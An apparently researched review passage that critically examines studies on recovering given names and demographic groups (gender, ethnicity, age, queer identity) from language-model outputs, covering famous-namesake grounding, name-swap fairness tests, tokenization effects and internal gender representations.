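The scores are harder to compare across runs than the rankings are. In the three additional runs, the means lie between 0.361 and 0.504, below all the means in the main run. Text length can't be the reason, because a longer text should make the name easier to recover, or at least no harder, yet the mean for GPT2-XL is 0.464 at 75 tokens, 0.549 at 150 and 0.491 at 300. Something else probably differed, but the paper doesn't mention it. One hint is that the appendix's sentiment tables contain names such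 as Lakisha and Darnell, which are missing from the printed lists of names.

The standard deviations are also strange. The figure for GPT2-XL at 300 tokens, 0.412, is too large to be the standard deviation of the names' scores. The tenth name on the list scored 0.805, and even if every name below the top ten had scored either 0 or 0.805, the standard deviation would be just under 0.40. The published figure most likely describes the individual two-name tests, which vary more than their averages. If so, many of these tests had an F1 near 0 or near 1. Scores near 0 arise when a classifier rarely predicts the name being scored, and a classifier that always predicts the same name averages only 0.33 over the two names. Classifiers that favour one name this heavily could explain the low means without the texts being any less informative.

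Comparing the additional runs with one another is safer. In GPT2-XL, all six stable names were easier to recover from 300 tokens than from 75. Bernie rose from 0.830 to 0.973 and Irma from 0.898 to 0.999. In GPT-2 medium, however, Bernie fell from 0.912 to 0.845 and Christian from 0.949 to 0.835. A longer text gives the guesser more clues, but it can also drift further off the subject.

Shwartz and colleagues left out the results for beam search, which generated near-identical texts for each name and so made every name trivial to classify. At each step, beam search extends several partial texts and keeps the few with the highest total probability. It makes no random choices, so the endings it generates for a name vary little.

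Suppose a model nearly always writes that Kevin is a software engineer who enjoys hiking, and that Brian is a marketing manager with two dogs. An SVM trained on a few samples would identify both names almost every time, but a person who hadn't seen those samples could not guess either name from the text. The model had to write some details about each name, and it repeats the same ones. Kevin's hiking doesn't come from a famous Kevin, and it may not reflect a stereotype either.

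The same problem would arise with an assistant that gives nearly identical answers to the same request, even if it samples them at random. Low output diversity raises the scores of all names, including those for which the model has no particular associations. The mean is therefore the first thing to check in such a study. If high scores come from famous bearers, a few names should score well above a low mean, as in GPT2-XL, whereas repetitive wording should bring the mean close to 1. If Bernie and Kevin both score 0.97, Bernie's score is not evidence of grounding.

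### Surnames and the test texts

The paper describes the removal of the name only as "excluding the name". It does not mention surnames, so the natural reading is that only the given name was removed. One of the printed endings for Donald continues with "Donald Trump and other Republicans". Removing "Donald" leaves "Trump", which is almost enough for an SVM to separate this text from one about Kevin.

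Surnames may thus have raised the scores considerably, but they are unlikely to account for all of the effect. The paper prints the GPT-2 small ending with the most negative sentiment for each of Bernie, Donald and Hillary. Only the one for Donald contains the person's own surname. The ending for Hillary describes her as a reckless candidate and mentions Russia, Vladimir Putin, WikiLeaks and Debbie Wasserman Schultz, who chaired the Democratic Party's national committee. The ending for Bernie mentions the minimum wage, the presidency and, several times, Trump. The word "Trump" would therefore also help to distinguish Bernie from Kevin, although it would be less useful for distinguishing him from Donald.

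Shwartz and colleagues do not state how they divided the texts between training and testing. With only 100 texts for each pair and thousands of different words, an SVM can usually find coefficients that separate its training texts almost perfectly, whether or not the texts contain any real clue to the name. If the researchers had scored the classifiers on their training texts, nearly every name would have had an F1 close to 1. The low means suggest that they set some texts aside, but we don't know how many, which affects how noisy each score is. They also don't specify how they calculated F1 within a pair. The sensible reading is that each name's average uses the F1 for identifying that name, but averaging the F1 for both names would also fit the description and would give different numbers.

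This does not cast doubt on the ranking of Bernie, Donald and Hillary in GPT-2, which held across four model sizes and four settings. But it means that 0.966 is not the probability of naming Bernie correctly and is not closely comparable with scores from other studies.

### Which person the model had in mind

A high recovery score shows that the texts generated for a name are distinctive. To show that this is because of a famous person with that name, Shwartz and colleagues ran several other tests. The most direct was to check what GPT2-XL predicted right after a given name. They tried four prompts: the name alone, a sentence that begins with a new report from CNN, a mention of a newly published biography, and an introduction of the speaker's best friend. The table gives the most likely next word, or the surname that followed when the next word was an initial, and its probability. The rank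 is the name's position among American men's or women's names in the 1990 census.

| Name | Rank | Name alone | News report | Biography | Best friend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donald | 15 | Trump, 70.8% | Trump, 99.0% | Trump, 93.2% | Trump, 34.1% |
| Hillary | 788 | Clinton, 80.9% | Clinton, 91.6% | Clinton, 82.9% | Clinton, 46.5% |
| Bernie | 757 | Sanders, 66.8% | Sanders, 95.9% | Sanders, 84.8% | Sanders, 24.9% |
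| Marco | 363 | Rubio, 15.2% | Rubio, 98.1% | Polo, 68.4% | no surname |
| Benjamin | 66 | Netanyahu, 10.8% | Netanyahu, 78.9% | Franklin, 61.3% | no surname |
| Robert | 3 | (B.) Reich, 2.1% | Mueller, 82.2% | (F.) Kennedy, 13.5% | no surname |
| Elizabeth | 5 | no surname | Warren, 90.1% | Taylor, 17.1% | no surname |
| Richard | 7 | (B.) Spencer, 2.1% | Nixon, 17.3% | Nixon, 76.8% | no surname |

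A news report about someone called Donald in those years was probably about the president, so 99.0% is a reasonable prediction. A politician is out of place in the best-friend prompt, but Trump, Clinton and Sanders were still the most likely continuations there. For the other five names, the effect disappeared in that prompt.

Names such as Marco and Benjamin need not have one fixed referent. For Marco, GPT2-XL predicted the senator Marco Rubio in the news and the traveller Marco Polo in a biography. The prompt can therefore affect which famous person a text is about, and a recovery experiment that opened with "In the thirteenth century, [NAME] was a" would presumably produce a different list of predictable names.

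The differences between the names depend on how common each name is, as well as how famous the person is. In 2018, the American media mentioned Robert Mueller, who led the investigation into Russian interference in the 2016 election, more than three times as often as Bernie Sanders. But Robert was the third most common man's name in the country, so the first name alone gives a model little basis for predicting Mueller, whereas a large share of the Bernies on the web are Sanders. Donald is an exception because, although the name is very common, the media mentioned Trump more than 2.8 million times, over seven times as often as Clinton, who came second among these eight people.

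These probabilities probably also understate the grounding. After "Hillary", a model that associates the name with Clinton may continue with "Rodham" or a verb. In the recovery prompt, "is a" already follows the name, so the model cannot give a surname next, and only the text it goes on to generate can indicate the person. The three names with a surname probability above 50% were also the three easiest to recover from GPT2-XL's texts. Marco and Benjamin, whose surnames had probabilities of 15% and 11% without context, do not appear in any of the top tens for GPT-2.

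### Training text, tone and swapped names

If famous people make certain names predictable, those names should vary with a model's training text. Shwartz and colleagues found that politicians' names were most prominent in the lists for GPT-2, which OpenAI trained on web pages. Transformer-XL was trained mainly on Wikipedia, and its one stable name was Virginia. The original GPT was trained mainly on fiction, and its main list has no leading politician's name, only names like Philip, Bryan and Beverly.

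The comparison suggests that training text has an effect but does not establish it, because the models differ in design too. XLNet was also trained mainly on web text, yet the politicians do not dominate its lists. Barack ranked first for GPT in all three additional runs, with scores up to 0.981, which is odd for a model trained on novels. Isolating the effect of the text would require training the same model twice, once with the news and once without it.

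The tone of the endings also differed between names. The researchers used an automatic sentiment analyser to score how negative each ending was, then averaged the scores for each name. In GPT-2 medium, Donald had the most negative endings, with an average of 0.629, followed by Bernie with 0.565. The mean for all names was 0.350. In GPT-2 small the order was reversed. The most positive names hardly differed from one another. Shwartz and colleagues conjecture that models write neutral texts about hypothetical people by default. If so, a markedly negative tone could indicate that the model is writing about someone real.

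This fits the politicians, but the lists also include other names. The most negative name in GPT2-XL was Alice, with 0.620, ahead of Donald with 0.546, and Ryan, Judy and Paul also scored above 0.5. In the fiction-trained GPT, every name had a negative tone, with a mean of 0.687 and a top score of only 0.808, for Noah. Negative sentiment alone is therefore weak evidence of a famous bearer. It is more useful for describing how grounding affects a text once other tests have established that grounding. The sentiment can also help the guesser, since "reckless" and "corruption" are clues just as "senator" is.

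The last companion test was for question-answering models. Shwartz and colleagues wrote 26 short templates with slots for two names, and asked which person fitted a description. In one, the first person is good with technology, the second is a Luddite, and the model must choose which is more likely to run a personal email server. The correct answer depends only on the roles, but a model that associates Hillary with news about Hillary Clinton's private email server might choose Hillary in either role. The researchers filled the templates with pairs of same-gender names, swapped the names, and counted how often the swap changed the outcome, which they called a flip.

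Most of the models had been further trained on SQuAD, a large collection of reading comprehension questions. In these models, swapping the names caused flips in 7.3% to 15.7% of cases. For RoBERTa-large, a model designed for classification, the rate was 9.8% overall. It was highest for Hillary (34.6%), followed by Emily (19.6%) and Meghan (18.4%). Meghan Markle was often in the news in 2018, but Emily has no obvious famous namesake, so here too fame can explain only some of the names on the lists.

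Some kinds of extra training reduced the effect. When RoBERTa-large was trained on RACE, a set of reading comprehension questions from school examinations, and then on SQuAD, the flip rate fell from 9.8% to 7.7%, and Hillary's rate halved to 17.1%. Its SQuAD score stayed the same. In the five most affected templates, however, the rate rose slightly, from 31.2% to 33.8%.

The final training set made a larger difference than RACE. RoBERTa-large trained on Winogrande, a set of puzzles about which of two people or things a sentence refers to, had a flip rate of only 2.5% on slightly adapted templates, and adding RACE reduced this to 0.2%. Shwartz and colleagues speculate that Winogrande uses so many names generically that the model learns to ignore who has them. If they are right, developers can weaken grounding through further training, without removing famous people from the original training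 text.

The same training might not make names harder to recover from generated text. RoBERTa answers questions and does not normally write paragraphs. The researchers did not repeat the recovery test on a generating model after training it on RACE. A model could also learn to ignore names in puzzles about two strangers and still write about a senator when prompted with "Bernie is a".

### Rare names and split names

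The recovery experiment partly confounds fame with rarity, which affects how its top scores can be interpreted. All the ordinary names on the list are among the most common in the country, whereas several of the famous ones are rare. Hillary and Bernie ranked below 750th in the census. Bernie and Kevin, for example, differ in both fame and rarity, so either difference could help the classifier tell them apart.

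A rare name might be predictable even if no famous person has it. If a model has seen a name only a few hundred times, a handful of web pages can determine most of the model's associations with it. The model may also produce odd text about an unfamiliar name. This could be why Barack stood out in the fiction-trained GPT, although that model may have learned something about Obama. A better comparison would include rare names without a famous bearer. If those were as hard to recover as Kevin, rarity could be ruled out. Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that they studied mainly frequent names and that how models treat very uncommon ones is equally important, especially for members of minorities.

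Donald is the best evidence for grounding because it does not have this problem. It was the fifteenth most common man's name in the census, and GPT2-XL's training data must have included text about a great many Donalds. Yet the texts generated about Donald were almost as recognisable as those about Bernie.

Later studies confirm that models treat names differently for reasons connected with frequency. Nayeem and Rafiei cite earlier research in which models represented less frequent names less reliably. In their Florida data, a name one standard deviation more frequent than another (on a logarithmic scale) had 2.9 times the odds of being a single token in at least one of the 12 tokenizers, while a name one standard deviation longer had about half the odds. A name's frequency, its length and whether it is split into several tokens are therefore correlated, and all three also correlate with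 ethnicity and gender.

In the doctoral dissertation *Uncovering, Understanding, and Mitigating Social Biases in Language Models*, supervised by a co-author of the 2020 paper, An (2025) tried to separate the effect of the group a name suggests from the effect of the number of tokens in it. An asked models to infer something about a person's character in everyday social situations, and changed only the first name. Both factors affected the answers, so a difference between two names that looks like a stereotype can come partly from how the tokenizer splits them.

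Nayeem and Rafiei went a step further and looked inside current open models. They formed 200 pairs of names with similar frequency, length and strength of association with the same ethnic and gender group. One name in each pair was a single token in the models they studied, and the other consisted of two or three. They put the names into prompts about a fellowship, a job, a medical assessment and a loan, and measured partway through the model's processing what probability it gave to various adjectives. The score for a name is

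S = sum over all adjectives of (probability of the adjective × its weight)

For the fellowship, "excellent" has a weight of 5.00, "promising" 0.94 and "lacking" −3.13. A model that gave "excellent" a probability of 0.10, "promising" 0.20 and "lacking" 0.05 would score 0.53. Whole and split names differed systematically on all four subjects and within all eight ethnic and gender groups. When the researchers shifted the model's internal state along the directions they had measured, its later choices changed.

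They do not conclude that splitting causes the differences, because it is unknown how often each name appeared in the training data, and voter rolls are only a rough substitute for that count. But their results suggest another reason a classifier might be able to tell two generated texts apart. If a model describes Emily and Emilee a little differently, the names can to some extent be recovered from the text, even though both suggest the same gender and neither has to belong to a celebrity. Nobody seems to have tested whether the difference is large enough to show in 50 paragraphs.

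### Evidence from newer models

No one appears to have published a rerun of the 2020 recovery experiment on models from 2025 or 2026. GPT2-XL's score of 0.966 for Bernie should not be applied to current systems. Those systems were trained on different news, and most have also gone through the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. An assistant given "Donald is a" may respond with a question about which Donald the user means, which GPT-2 was very unlikely to do.

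Some recent studies deal with parts of the question. Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, searched for single neurons that represent well-known people, places and organisations. A neuron here is a small unit of the model that responds to some pattern in the input and adds something to the model's internal state. For each of 200 entities, they wrote prompts such as "The role of Donald Trump" and "The origin of Donald Trump", standardised every neuron's response against its response to unrelated text, and computed

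stability = (mean response)² / standard deviation of the responses

The neuron with the highest value responds both strongly and consistently to the entity. In Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, 99% of these highest-value neurons were in the first six of 28 layers.

The researchers then reversed the output of the neuron for Barack Obama. The model's recall of facts about Obama fell to 12% of its normal level, while its recall of facts about Trump stayed at almost 100%. Of the 200 neurons, 131 had a similarly specific effect. In another test, the researchers replaced the name in a question with the letter X and switched on the entity's neuron at that position. They used 109 questions that the model could answer when it saw the name. A correct answer was among the model's five most likely for 63.3% of these questions, compared with 1.8% when they switched on a different entity's neuron.

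This is a plausible mechanism for grounding. If "Donald" alone switched on the neuron for Trump, everything the model wrote afterwards would draw on facts about him. But Yona and colleagues mostly used full names and measured the response at the last token, which for Donald Trump belongs to the surname. The last word seems to matter a lot, because Helen of Troy shares a neuron with the city of Troy, and the football club Atlético de Madrid shares one with Madrid. A few figures known only by a given name, including David, Paul and Peter, also had neurons that passed the test. So a single given name can lead to stored facts about one person, at least when the question is about that person. Whether it does so in a neutral sentence remains unknown. The effects were much weaker in models from other families.

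*Who Does This Name Remind You of?* (2026) deliberately uses the link between names and famous people to guess a person's nationality. In its method, a language model first lists up to four real, famous people with the same or a similar name, including people who share only the given name. Such a request can show which celebrities a model associates with "Donald", but not whether it would make the same association when asked about a neighbour of that name.

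There is also some evidence that models do not generally favour famous people. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026), models chose between two candidates when their knowledge, as measured by separate questions, did not settle the answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the better-known candidate in 45% or 47% of cases, depending on the setting, DeepSeek V3.2 in 46% or 49%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro in exactly half of only 66 cases. In a related test with scientists' names, the models were less likely to answer wrongly when the wrong candidate was the more famous one.

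The task is quite different from continuing "Donald is a". The prompt includes both candidates, so the model doesn't have to supply a person. A model might well choose fairly between two scientists and still continue "Donald is a" as if it were about the president.

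## Stereotypes of gender, ethnicity and age

Most given names have no bearer famous enough to dominate what a model writes. If a reader can still narrow down the name from the text, the clues often point to a group, such as women or people born in the 1980s. Researchers who study these clues often treat them as evidence that a model is biased.

### Recovering the group from generated text

In *Marked Personas* (2023), GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 wrote 2,700 descriptions of invented people from prompts that stated a gender and an ethnicity. For each group, an SVM then classified whether a description was of someone in that group, with 96% accuracy for GPT-4 and 92% for GPT-3.5. The models' descriptions also contained more stereotypes than human-written ones.

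In *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025) applied the same method to self-descriptions and social media bios from five open models. They covered 15 groups, combining five ethnicities with three genders. Some prompts stated the group ("a Hispanic woman"), while others gave only a title and a surname ("Ms. Garcia"), so the study did not test given names. Before training the SVM, they masked all names, pronouns and demographic terms that the model had repeated from the prompt, and accuracy was still generally above 90%.

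However, each classifier only had to make a yes-or-no prediction, for example whether a text came from an Asian woman. If the 15 groups supplied equal numbers of test texts, a program that always predicted "no" would be right for 14 texts out of 15, or 93%. The paper does not report this baseline. The 96% in *Marked Personas* is somewhat better evidence, because it also covers classifiers for gender alone and ethnicity alone, where always predicting "no" would score lower.

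The masking also left some obvious clues, because it removed only words that were in the prompt. The words most typical of Hispanic women's self-descriptions included "latina" and "mujer" (Spanish for "woman"), and "african" was typical of Black women's. These words identify the group almost as directly as the label does. Other typical words, such as "resilience" for Black women and "beer" for White men, are closer to what people usually mean by a stereotype.

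Comparisons between prompts are more informative because they do not depend on the baseline. When Lutz and colleagues replaced the explicit label with a title and surname, accuracy fell by 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points, depending on the model. The language of the texts changed much more. With one type of explicit prompt, OLMo-2-32B wrote 98.8% of the Hispanic self-descriptions in a language other than English, although the whole prompt was in English. With surnames like Garcia, it wrote nearly all of them in English. Texts prompted with a name thus seem to contain weaker signs of the group than texts prompted with a label.

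In a harder test by Ghosal and colleagues, four open models acted out everyday conversations, for instance with a landlord, a doctor or a friend, in which one person had a stated identity. Of the 32 identity phrases, 20 were queer (such as "gay man"), nine specified that the person was not queer (such as "straight woman") and three were neutral ("man", "woman" and "person"). Nobody asked for a self-description, so the models had no particular reason to mention the identity. The researchers removed the identity terms, then trained a naive Bayes classifier on half of the texts. This type of classifier estimates how common each word is in each group and ignores word order.

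The classifier's recall for queer texts was between 0.73 and 0.94, and nearly always higher than for the other two groups. Most of the phrases were queer, so a tendency to answer "queer" could explain part of this. The table gives the recall for conversations with a friend. Its last column gives the overall accuracy, assuming each phrase supplied the same number of texts. Under that assumption, always answering "queer" would be 62.5% accurate.

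| Model | Queer | Stated not to be queer | Neutral | Accuracy over all texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.83 | 92% |
| gemma-3-27b | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.76 | 89% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.33 | 72% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.79 | 0.48 | 0.34 | 66% |

Llama and Gemma clearly wrote different texts for the three groups. For gpt-oss-120b, the classifier did little better than the constant answer, but it did find some clues, since its recall averaged 0.54 over the groups, compared with 0.33 for a constant answer. A few of the clues were leftover group labels, as the words most typical of queer texts still include "queer" for one model and "binary", presumably from "non-binary", for two.

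Human readers provide firmer evidence, since they are unlikely to notice small differences in word frequency. Ghosal and colleagues showed 204 masked texts from each of two models, Gemma and Llama, to annotators who identified as LGBTQ+. They estimate that 38% of Gemma's queer texts and 74% of Llama's contained a recognisable sign of the identity, and the annotators judged nearly all of those texts correctly. In one example, Gemma was asked about holiday plans. Its answer as a gay man complained about an aunt who asked whether his boyfriend was "just a friend", while its answer as a cis man described plans for a small family gathering.

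Masking given names can itself give a clue to a person's gender. *Gender biases in GPT-4 short biographies* (De Cesare, 2026) examines how texts refer to 140 eminent Italian and French people. Wikipedia's entries used the surname alone for 69% of references to men but about a quarter of references to women, who more often appeared with their first or full name. The same difference appeared in GPT-4's biographies, where it was sometimes larger. So if a researcher replaces every given name with a blank, a text with many blanks is more likely to be about a woman.

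### Stereotype or accurate description

Even high accuracy does not show that the texts are stereotyped. *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations* (An, Baumler and colleagues, 2025) uses a collection of online biographies in which 90.9% of the nurses are women. If a model's texts had the same share, a reader who guessed a woman's name for every nurse would get the gender right 90.9% of the time, compared with 100% if the model made every nurse a woman. Only the difference of about nine percentage points would come from exaggeration.

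van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating the Modal Worker*, found exaggeration of this kind on a large scale. They compared more than 1.5 million worker profiles by GPT-4, Gemini 2.5, DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral-medium with US labour statistics for 41 occupations. The models' workers varied less in gender and ethnicity than real workers do, and each occupation tended towards one dominant profile. Nearly all housekeepers were Hispanic, for instance, and Black workers almost disappeared from many occupations.

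A detail can also reveal a person's group even when it is true of hardly anyone in that group. In *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models* (2025), Llama 3.1 70B answered "rabbi" for 24% of the prompts with White names when it had to supply an occupation. Far fewer than 24% of White Americans are rabbis, but someone who guesses that an American rabbi is White will usually be right. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave similarly lopsided answers for men, 95.2% of which were "engineer".

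Accuracy is the right standard for only some tasks. Lutz and colleagues argue that there is little evidence that real people describe themselves differently because of ethnicity and gender alone, so they count any such difference between simulated groups as undesirable. They do expect simulated groups to disagree on survey questions, because real groups do. Ghosal and colleagues accept that a model may write more about workplace discrimination when it portrays queer people in India, who experience more of it. But they object when simulated doctors steer conversations with queer patients towards sexual health or medical transition. The models' recommendation letters covered much the same topics for queer people as for others, which shows that the models can write about a queer person without dwelling on that identity.

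### Choosing a name for a description

Bhetwal and colleagues had models choose which of two first names better suited a sentence. The names came from the 500 most popular for each sex in the 1980s and the 2010s. Half of the pairs combined names of the same gender from different decades, and the other half combined a man's and a woman's name from the same decade. Using 30 sentences and 2,000 rounds per model, they collected 300,000 answers.

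The researchers report that the models preferred female, older, popular and white-sounding names, but their strongest preference was for whichever name came first. The odds of choosing the first name were between 2.5 and 22 to 1, depending on the model. At 22 to 1, the model picks the first name 96% of the time when nothing else separates the two. The researchers randomised the order, so this doesn't favour any group, but it means that the content of the sentence had little influence on many of the answers.

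Gender had the next largest effect. Moving the more masculine name to second place multiplied the odds of the first name by 1.28 to 2.20. The paper gives a range of 0.88 to 1.47 for white-sounding names, but this is not comparable with the range for gender because it counts the statistical model's coefficient twice instead of once. On the same scale as gender, the range for race is 0.94 to 1.21. A value below 1 means that the model leaned slightly away from white-sounding names, as Llama and Gemma did, although the paper's discussion attributes a preference for these names to all the models.

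There are other reasons for caution. The abstract mentions six models, but the results table has only five. Two rows are labelled Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, but the description of the experiment lists the much smaller Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 2 2B. Either way, all the models are small compared with those behind commercial chatbots. The researchers call the task contrived, since a forced choice between two names differs from free writing and from real decisions.

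The preference for older names may not be a bias. Four of the paper's five example sentences concern a 45th birthday, a retirement plan, a tax return and a 20th high school reunion, and someone with a name typical of the 2010s is probably too young for any of these. The younger name is the better choice only in the fifth, about a person who will soon start high school. A model with accurate information about when names were popular and no age bias would therefore also prefer older names on average across these sentences.

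In *Evaluating Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Döll, Döhring and Müller (2024) asked four models for ten possible first names for a person in each of 45 occupations, and repeated each request ten times. They plotted the share of women's names against the share of women in each occupation in the US workforce. If the two shares matched, the line through the points would have a slope of 1, but the slopes were between 0.35 and 0.59. GPT-4o's line rises from 19% women's names for an occupation with no women to 54% for one with only women. When the same models completed a sentence with "he", "she" or a related pronoun, the slopes were between 0.69 and 0.90.

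The request for a list probably explains part of this difference. A model can balance men and women across ten names, but not in a single pronoun. The sample answer for a cashier, for example, begins with Emily, John, Sarah and Michael. Döll and colleagues also set the temperature close to zero, so the ten repetitions may have returned nearly identical lists, which would make the 100 names per occupation effectively a much smaller sample.

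In *More Women, Same Stereotypes*, Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2025) asked ten models for story openings about one person at a time. Each model wrote 75 openings for each of 106 occupations, and a program inferred the main character's gender from the name. The program's labels matched human labels in 98.8% of the 3,000 stories checked. Women made up at least 80% of the characters in 35 occupations, and men made up at least 80% in only five.

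Yet the order of the occupations, from most female to most male, remained conventional. Chen and colleagues measured this with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and around 0 if they are unrelated. The models scored between 0.46 and 0.74 against people's ratings of how masculine each occupation seems, and between 0.34 and 0.66 against labour statistics. The ratings were the closer match for every model, although for GPT-4o the difference was only 0.03. The ratings were published in 2003 and the labour statistics are from 2023, so changes in the occupations may explain part of the difference.

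A general excess of women makes a character's gender easier to guess even without stereotypes about occupations. If 80% of the characters in every occupation were women, always guessing "woman" would be right 80% of the time, and knowing the occupation would not help. A default woman's name could contribute to this excess by raising the share of women in every occupation. Chen and colleagues suspect that instruction tuning and preference alignment cause the excess. GPT2-XL, which had neither, made 82% of its main characters men, but it is also older and smaller than the other models and was trained on different text, so the difference may have other causes.

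### Changing only the name

Researchers test how a chatbot treats users with different names by keeping the request the same and changing only the name, which stories and forced choices do not do. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* applied this method to ChatGPT, which can store a user's name in its memory, and looked for "user name bias", meaning bias associated with the demographic information in the name. ChatGPT's answers to the same request vary even when the name stays the same, so a difference between one answer for Maria and one for Emily does not prove bias. Bias shows only in the statistics of many answers, and a single user would be unlikely to notice it.

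The choice of names affects the results of such a test. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* began with the 1,000 most frequent names for each ethnic group and kept only the 20 men's and 20 women's names that scored as most distinctive of that group. Highly distinctive names make an effect easier to detect, but most people's names are less distinctive, so the effect on them may be smaller.

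In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026), Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues ask whether a name is a good stand-in for a group. They cite *Presumed Cultural Identity* (2025), by Pawar and colleagues, among the studies in which models respond to the identity a name implies. Their own experiment used 14.8 million prompts in which a user asks whether to see a doctor, what salary to request or whether some treatment is illegal. The right answer never depended on the user's race or gender.

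The researchers signalled race in four ways: a first name in the chatbot's memory, an explicit statement such as "User is a Black male", an earlier conversation with a real person from the group, and the question reworded in African American English. For each cue, they measured how much Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo-2 7B and GPT-5.2 changed their answers compared with the same questions without a cue.

Adding a name to the prompt changed the models' answers, but the race that the name suggested made almost no difference. The effects of Black and White names had a correlation of about 0.99. The effects of names from three different lists also had a correlation of 0.99, even though the lists had few names in common. This agreement between lists is therefore not strong evidence that the models respond to the group behind the name.

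The models often did not connect a name with a race. Tonneau and colleagues asked them to guess the user's race and allowed "unknown" as an answer. GPT-5.2 guessed "Black" for 99.3% of the prompts that stated the user was Black, but for only 8.6% to 35.6% of those with a distinctively Black name, depending on the list of names. Llama did so for 4.7% to 11.2% of the prompts with such names. A name-swap test can therefore miss a bias that would appear if the model identified the user's race. In a direct comparison, the race that the model inferred had a larger effect than the race that the cue was supposed to signal.

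Different cues led to opposite conclusions for eight of the nine combinations of model and type of advice. Black users appeared to get more favourable answers with at least one cue and White users with another, and the difference was too large to be due to chance. In 32.4% of cases, a researcher who used only one cue would have contradicted the result from most of the cues.

*Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues, 2026) helps explain how earlier conversations can produce such differences. In its tests, average salary recommendations differed by at most $571 between demographic groups, but by up to $20,000 between individual conversations. The topic of the conversation predicted the advice better than the user's demographics did. If two groups tend to talk about different things, a model can give them different advice without identifying either group.

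### Gender representations inside a model

A model's answers don't show whether it has registered the gender of a name and not acted on it, so some researchers look inside the model. A language model represents each word as a long list of numbers, called an embedding, which also depends on the surrounding text. An and colleagues took nine pairs of words such as "she" and "he", placed both members of each pair in the same Wikipedia sentences, and calculated the main direction in which their embeddings differed. The gender score of a name is then

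score = n · g

where n is the name's embedding and g is the gender direction. The dot means that one multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. A higher score means a more feminine representation.

The researchers calculated this score for 470 first names in four small open models. A simple classifier using the score sorted the names into male and female with 65% to 81% accuracy, compared with 47% to 59% for a random direction. The score's correlation with the share of women among a name's bearers in US records was 0.65 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.40 in Mistral 7B. When the researchers asked the models directly whether a name was male or female, the answers followed the records more closely, with correlations of 0.87 and 0.91, so much of what these models have learned about the gender of names is accurate.

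The surrounding text changes a name's gender score. "Jody" scores as more feminine in a sentence that calls Jody a nurse, and more masculine in one about a comedian. In most of the models, occupations affected the scores of ambiguous names like Jody much more than those of clearly male or female names.

An and colleagues then tested whether the score could predict unfair decisions. They removed the original names and pronouns from biographies, inserted each of the 470 names into the same 270 biographies for each of 28 occupations, and had the models predict the person's occupation. Llama recognised dietitians more often when they had a feminine name (a correlation of 0.68) and pastors more often when they had a masculine one (−0.55). For one dietitian's biography, it predicted "personal trainer" when the name was Duc or Hunter, and "dietitian" when it was Bonnie.

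The researchers doubt that the gender score can serve as a bias detector, because its effect on the model's internal probabilities does not always match the name's effect on the model's answers. Across the 28 occupations, the two effects had a correlation of 0.61 in Llama and 0.76 in Mistral. But for nurses in Llama, the name's femininity correlated strongly with correct answers (0.66), while the gender score hardly correlated with the probability of "nurse" (0.12). For accountants, the name's femininity hardly correlated with correct answers (−0.10), while the score had a clearer negative correlation with the probability of "accountant" (−0.42). Someone who relied on the score would have missed the bias for nurses and wrongly flagged accountants.

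Two other studies also found that a model's behaviour does not always reflect its internal associations. In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026), changing a user's stated race or gender altered the models' expertise scores but had little effect on the reading level of their answers. The researchers conclude that tests of behaviour underestimate the associations inside the models.

In *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, Shan and Mueller (2025) separated a model's ability to recognise the group a name suggests from its tendency to stereotype that group. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks down a model's internal state into many individual features, to find the features in Gemma-2-9B that contributed to stereotypes about professions. Switching these off reduced race and gender stereotypes, but the model could still recognise the groups, so recognition doesn't have to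 lead to bias. However, switching off the corresponding features for education made the bias worse.

### From a predictable group to a biased model

Concluding that a model is biased because a classifier can tell which of its texts are about women assumes that the classifier's score beats a sensible baseline, that gender and not something else produced the clue the classifier used, that the texts differ more than they should, and that the difference matters to someone. Even the first assumption needs checking, because a classifier that always answers "no" can be 93% accurate in a test with 15 groups.

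The clue may have another source, because names differ in more than the group they are meant to signal. Tonneau and colleagues point out that a name also conveys social class. Lutz and colleagues used "Mr. Jeanbaptiste" to suggest a Black American, and one model described him as a 35-year-old history enthusiast from Paris. A classifier could learn to associate "Paris" with this group and be marked correct, even though the model had not written about a Black American. Changing only the name proves that the name caused a difference, but not which of its associations was responsible.

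How much the texts should differ depends on how people use names. If nearly everyone called Jennifer is a woman, a model is right to write "she" about Jennifer, and recovering the gender from its text is not evidence of prejudice. For other names, the right answer depends on the country. Döll and colleagues note that Andrea is usually a man's name in Italy and a woman's in many other countries, and that Yuri is a man's name in Russia but typically a woman's in Japan. A model that always makes Andrea a woman would be reasonable for stories set in Ohio but odd for stories set in Milan.

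Birth year matters too, because the gender associated with a name can change over time. According to figures that Döll and colleagues cite, the share of American newborns with a unisex name rose from 9.6% in 1990 to 16.6% in 2023, and parents now give some formerly male names mostly to girls. A model that treats such a name as male may therefore be less accurate for children than for older people. The names in a test also need to match the ages of the people in the texts. Otherwise, a correct guess about someone's generation can look like a preference for older or younger people.

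A fair comparison would apply the same classifier to human-written texts about real people with the same names. If it recovered the gender from 80% of those texts and 95% of the model's, the 15-point difference would need an explanation. Equal scores would not rule out stereotyping by the model, because the clues could be different, such as "sister" in the human texts and "resilience" in the generated ones. Human writers also have stereotypes, so a model could match them and still be inaccurate.

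A difference in a model's answers to men and women can be unfair even if it reflects a real difference between the groups. A model that recommended lower salaries to women might reflect what women earn on average, but a group's average is a poor basis for advising a particular applicant. The salary questions in Tonneau and colleagues' experiment stated the job, the location and the applicant's education and experience, so there was no legitimate reason for the user's gender to affect the answer.

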